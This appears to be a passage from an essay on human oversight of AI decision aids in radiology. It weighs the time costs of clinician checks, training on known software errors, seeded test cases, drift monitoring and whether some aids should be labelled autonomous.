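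The extra arbitration takes much less time than removing one reader saves. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* uses averages of 25 seconds for one reading of a mammogram and 132 seconds for arbitration. Removing one reader therefore saves about 42 minutes per 100 women. If two readers normally disagree on about 3.5 of the 100, as in the English screening trial, a 38% rise in arbitrations adds 1.3, which take about three minutes.

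This arrangement completely protects the radiologist's first judgement, because she gives it without seeing the AI's. Its weakness is that she and the AI can make the same error, and if both miss a faint tumour, nobody looks at the image again. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of retinal photographs, points out that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them.

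### Training with known errors

General warnings don't seem to be enough. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had taken a course on AI, and the medical students in Hayden's study had a lecture on AI's limitations before using the chatbot, but AI still misled some of them.

More specific training would cover the mistakes that clinicians' own software makes. The mammography researchers recommend teaching from cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed. Their leader, Filippo Pesapane, argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that trainees should learn how a model fails in the local population and how it affects their perception.

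Training clinicians on the mistakes their decision aid tends to make could help them recognise which cases need a second look, which a general warning to be careful does not do. A radiologist who knows that her software misses tumours near the chest wall can check that area every time, which might take five seconds. The training takes place outside clinical sessions. But the mistakes may change when the vendor updates the software. The training also still needs a trial that counts how many of the aid's errors trained and untrained clinicians catch, in both quiet and busy conditions.

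### What a 20-second check costs

All these measures depend on the clinician having time to check. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions for real oversight: time to assess the output, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. A hospital can provide the time by protecting part of the day for reading or capping cases per shift.

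If a radiologist has a list of 100 cases and spends 20 seconds on each checking the aid's output, the checks take just over 33 minutes in total. How much that matters depends on how long a case normally takes.

| Usual time per case | 100 cases without the check | 100 cases with the check | Cases that fit in the original time with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 42 minutes | 75 minutes | 55 |
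| 1 minute | 100 minutes | 133 minutes | 75 |
| 5 minutes | 500 minutes | 533 minutes | 93 |

For screening mammograms, the check would add 20 seconds to a 25-second reading. In an arrangement like MASAI's, radiologists do about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, which saves 2,250 seconds. Checking each of the 110 readings would take 2,200 seconds, almost the whole saving. A programme that introduces AI to cope with a shortage of radiologists is therefore unlikely to add the check to every mammogram.

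The check adds proportionally little time to longer cases, but on a busy shift it can still cause long delays. In the earlier queueing example, a radiologist who took five minutes per scan and was busy 90% of the time kept patients waiting 45 minutes on average. If each scan takes 20 seconds longer, she is busy 96% of the time, and the average wait rises to 128 minutes. Sending about 6% of her scans to a colleague would bring the wait back to 48 minutes. The hospital can make the check workable by reducing her caseload. Otherwise, she will see the queue growing and have a strong reason to drop the check.

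The cases above a cap still need a reader. If nobody is available, those patients wait longer, and some may have an urgent condition that the software missed. No trial described here has tested whether protected time or a cap raises the catch rate. The experiments with countdowns suggest that either could, but Taib's readers did badly on the unmarked cancers even though they had no apparent time limit. Extra time helps only if clinicians use it to search areas the aid has not marked.

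### Seeded cases and monitoring

To test whether its clinicians catch the aid's errors, a hospital can mix in test cases on the worklist for which it already knows the right answer and the aid's mistake. The software would need a safeguard to keep reports on these cases out of real patients' records.

Seeding test cases may also counter the loss of vigilance that AHRQ warns of when an AI rarely makes errors. One test case in every 100 adds about 1% to the reading time. The test cases should include both missed disease and false alarms, so that the hospital can measure how often clinicians catch each kind of error.

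The harder problem is collecting enough cases. A hospital would need roughly 40 seeded errors in each condition to tell a catch rate of 60% on quiet shifts from one of 30% on busy shifts. With one seeded error per 100 cases, that would take 8,000 cases. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take nearly 400 errors in each condition, or about 80,000 cases. A large department could collect 8,000 cases fairly quickly, but only by pooling its staff, so it would learn how catch rates differ between shifts but very little about any one radiologist.

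*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a smaller scheme for detecting automation bias. Each reader reviewed 18 chest X-rays with AI output in each of ten sessions over three months, and the researchers tracked how often reader and AI agreed. If the AI were wrong on one X-ray in ten, each session would contain about two AI errors, too few to estimate how often the reader catches them. The readers also worked in a separate review tool, so we can't tell from the results how they would respond to the AI when working through a full list of patients.

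*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) used ordinary hospital records to follow 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at a US health system that introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. When the software found no clot, they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

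The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it. Workload could also have contributed, because the number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. Patient deaths did not noticeably change, which is some reassurance. But radiologists and software agreed on most scans, so a modest rise in missed errors would hardly show in the death rate.

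The records also covered how often radiologists moved the cursor over the software's alerts. Those who did so for 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of the software's positive findings, as did those who did so for 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think the first group was bypassing the alerts and the second was examining them.

Repeat scans don't show whether the radiologist or the software was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the software's advice and the patient had another scan within 30 days, neither the radiologist nor the software found a clot on the repeat scan in 54% of cases. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the clot may have cleared. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan, and they were probably not typical.

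To get an independent judgement of the original scans, a hospital could have a second radiologist re-read a random sample without seeing the software's output or the first report. It could then compare catch rates by hour of the shift and number of cases waiting. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA* similarly called for systems like those that track the effects of drugs after they go on sale. Re-reading takes radiologist time, but the hospital can schedule it for quiet hours, unlike a check at the moment of diagnosis.

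### Labelling some aids as autonomous

If monitoring shows that clinicians' review adds nothing, a hospital can try to repair it or stop relying on it. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that human watchfulness is an unreliable safeguard. According to HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a Viewpoint in *The Lancet* describes such oversight as often "symbolic rather than substantive", partly because of time pressure. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* says that manufacturers use clinician review to shift their products' risk onto users.

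These criticisms support validating some aids for use without a clinician's review and labelling them as autonomous, as the FDA did with IDx-DR. The manufacturer would have to show that the software is accurate enough without a clinician to catch its errors. The label would also match actual practice, so patients and courts would know that nobody had checked the result.

Accuracy can also be a reason to do this. When a clinician's catch rate is below the break-even value, her review makes the results worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies in which AI systems alone did better on complex medical reasoning than people who had access to them. In Everett's trial, the model alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), which was not significantly different from the score of physicians using it. Most of these results come from written cases,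 where somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include.

Autonomous reporting could also free time for the cases that need it. The radiologist with 60 films and two hours has two minutes for each. If validated software reported 24 of the most clearly normal films without her, she would have three minutes and 20 seconds for each of the rest, provided that the hospital did not use the time saved to give her more films.

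The strongest objection concerns rare diseases. Suppose a dangerous condition affects one patient in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the software detects at least 90% of such patients, a manufacturer would need to test it on 29 of them without a miss, and would have to screen about 290,000 ordinary patients to find that many. It could collect known cases from several hospitals, but those might be easier to detect than the ones doctors overlook. A hurried radiologist may also miss a rare disease, but she can notice that something looks odd without being able to name it. Software that reports only clearly normal images and passes anything unusual to a clinician would reduce this risk, if it could reliably recognise what is unusual.

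The software's performance can also drift when a hospital buys a new scanner, serves different patients or installs an update. A rise in overrides may reveal the change if a clinician reads every case, but otherwise the hospital has to look for it. Suppose the software issues 10,000 normal reports a month and radiologists re-read 500 of them. If the share of reports that miss a disease doubles from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the expected number of misses in the sample rises from one every two months to one a month. The hospital could take most of a year to notice the increase. It would also have to track patients' later diagnoses and, after any major change, stop using the software until it had been retested.

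The accountability objection is partly about who knows the patient. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) says the individual clinician presumably knows both the patient and the health system, and notes how much of the work of keeping AI safe falls on that person. Regulators can't supply this knowledge in advance, and a radiologist who has no time to open the referral letter isn't supplying it either.

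In a survey described in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none thought AI should manage routine clinical decisions without a physician's oversight. Physicians have a professional interest in the answer, as do the investor and the health-technology executive who argue the opposite in the same article. European law may also prevent AI from making clinical decisions alone, because the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* notes that regulators still have to define this oversight, and that their definition might eventually allow AI to read low-risk mammograms alone.

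Labelling software as autonomous would at least require someone to decide who is accountable for it before it is used. The manufacturer could answer for its accuracy on the patients the label covers. The hospital could answer for using it only on those patients, watching for drift and giving people a way to ask for a human reading. If a regulator has assessed an aid only as advice, a hospital shouldn't be able to make it autonomous simply by letting its clinicians stop checking it.
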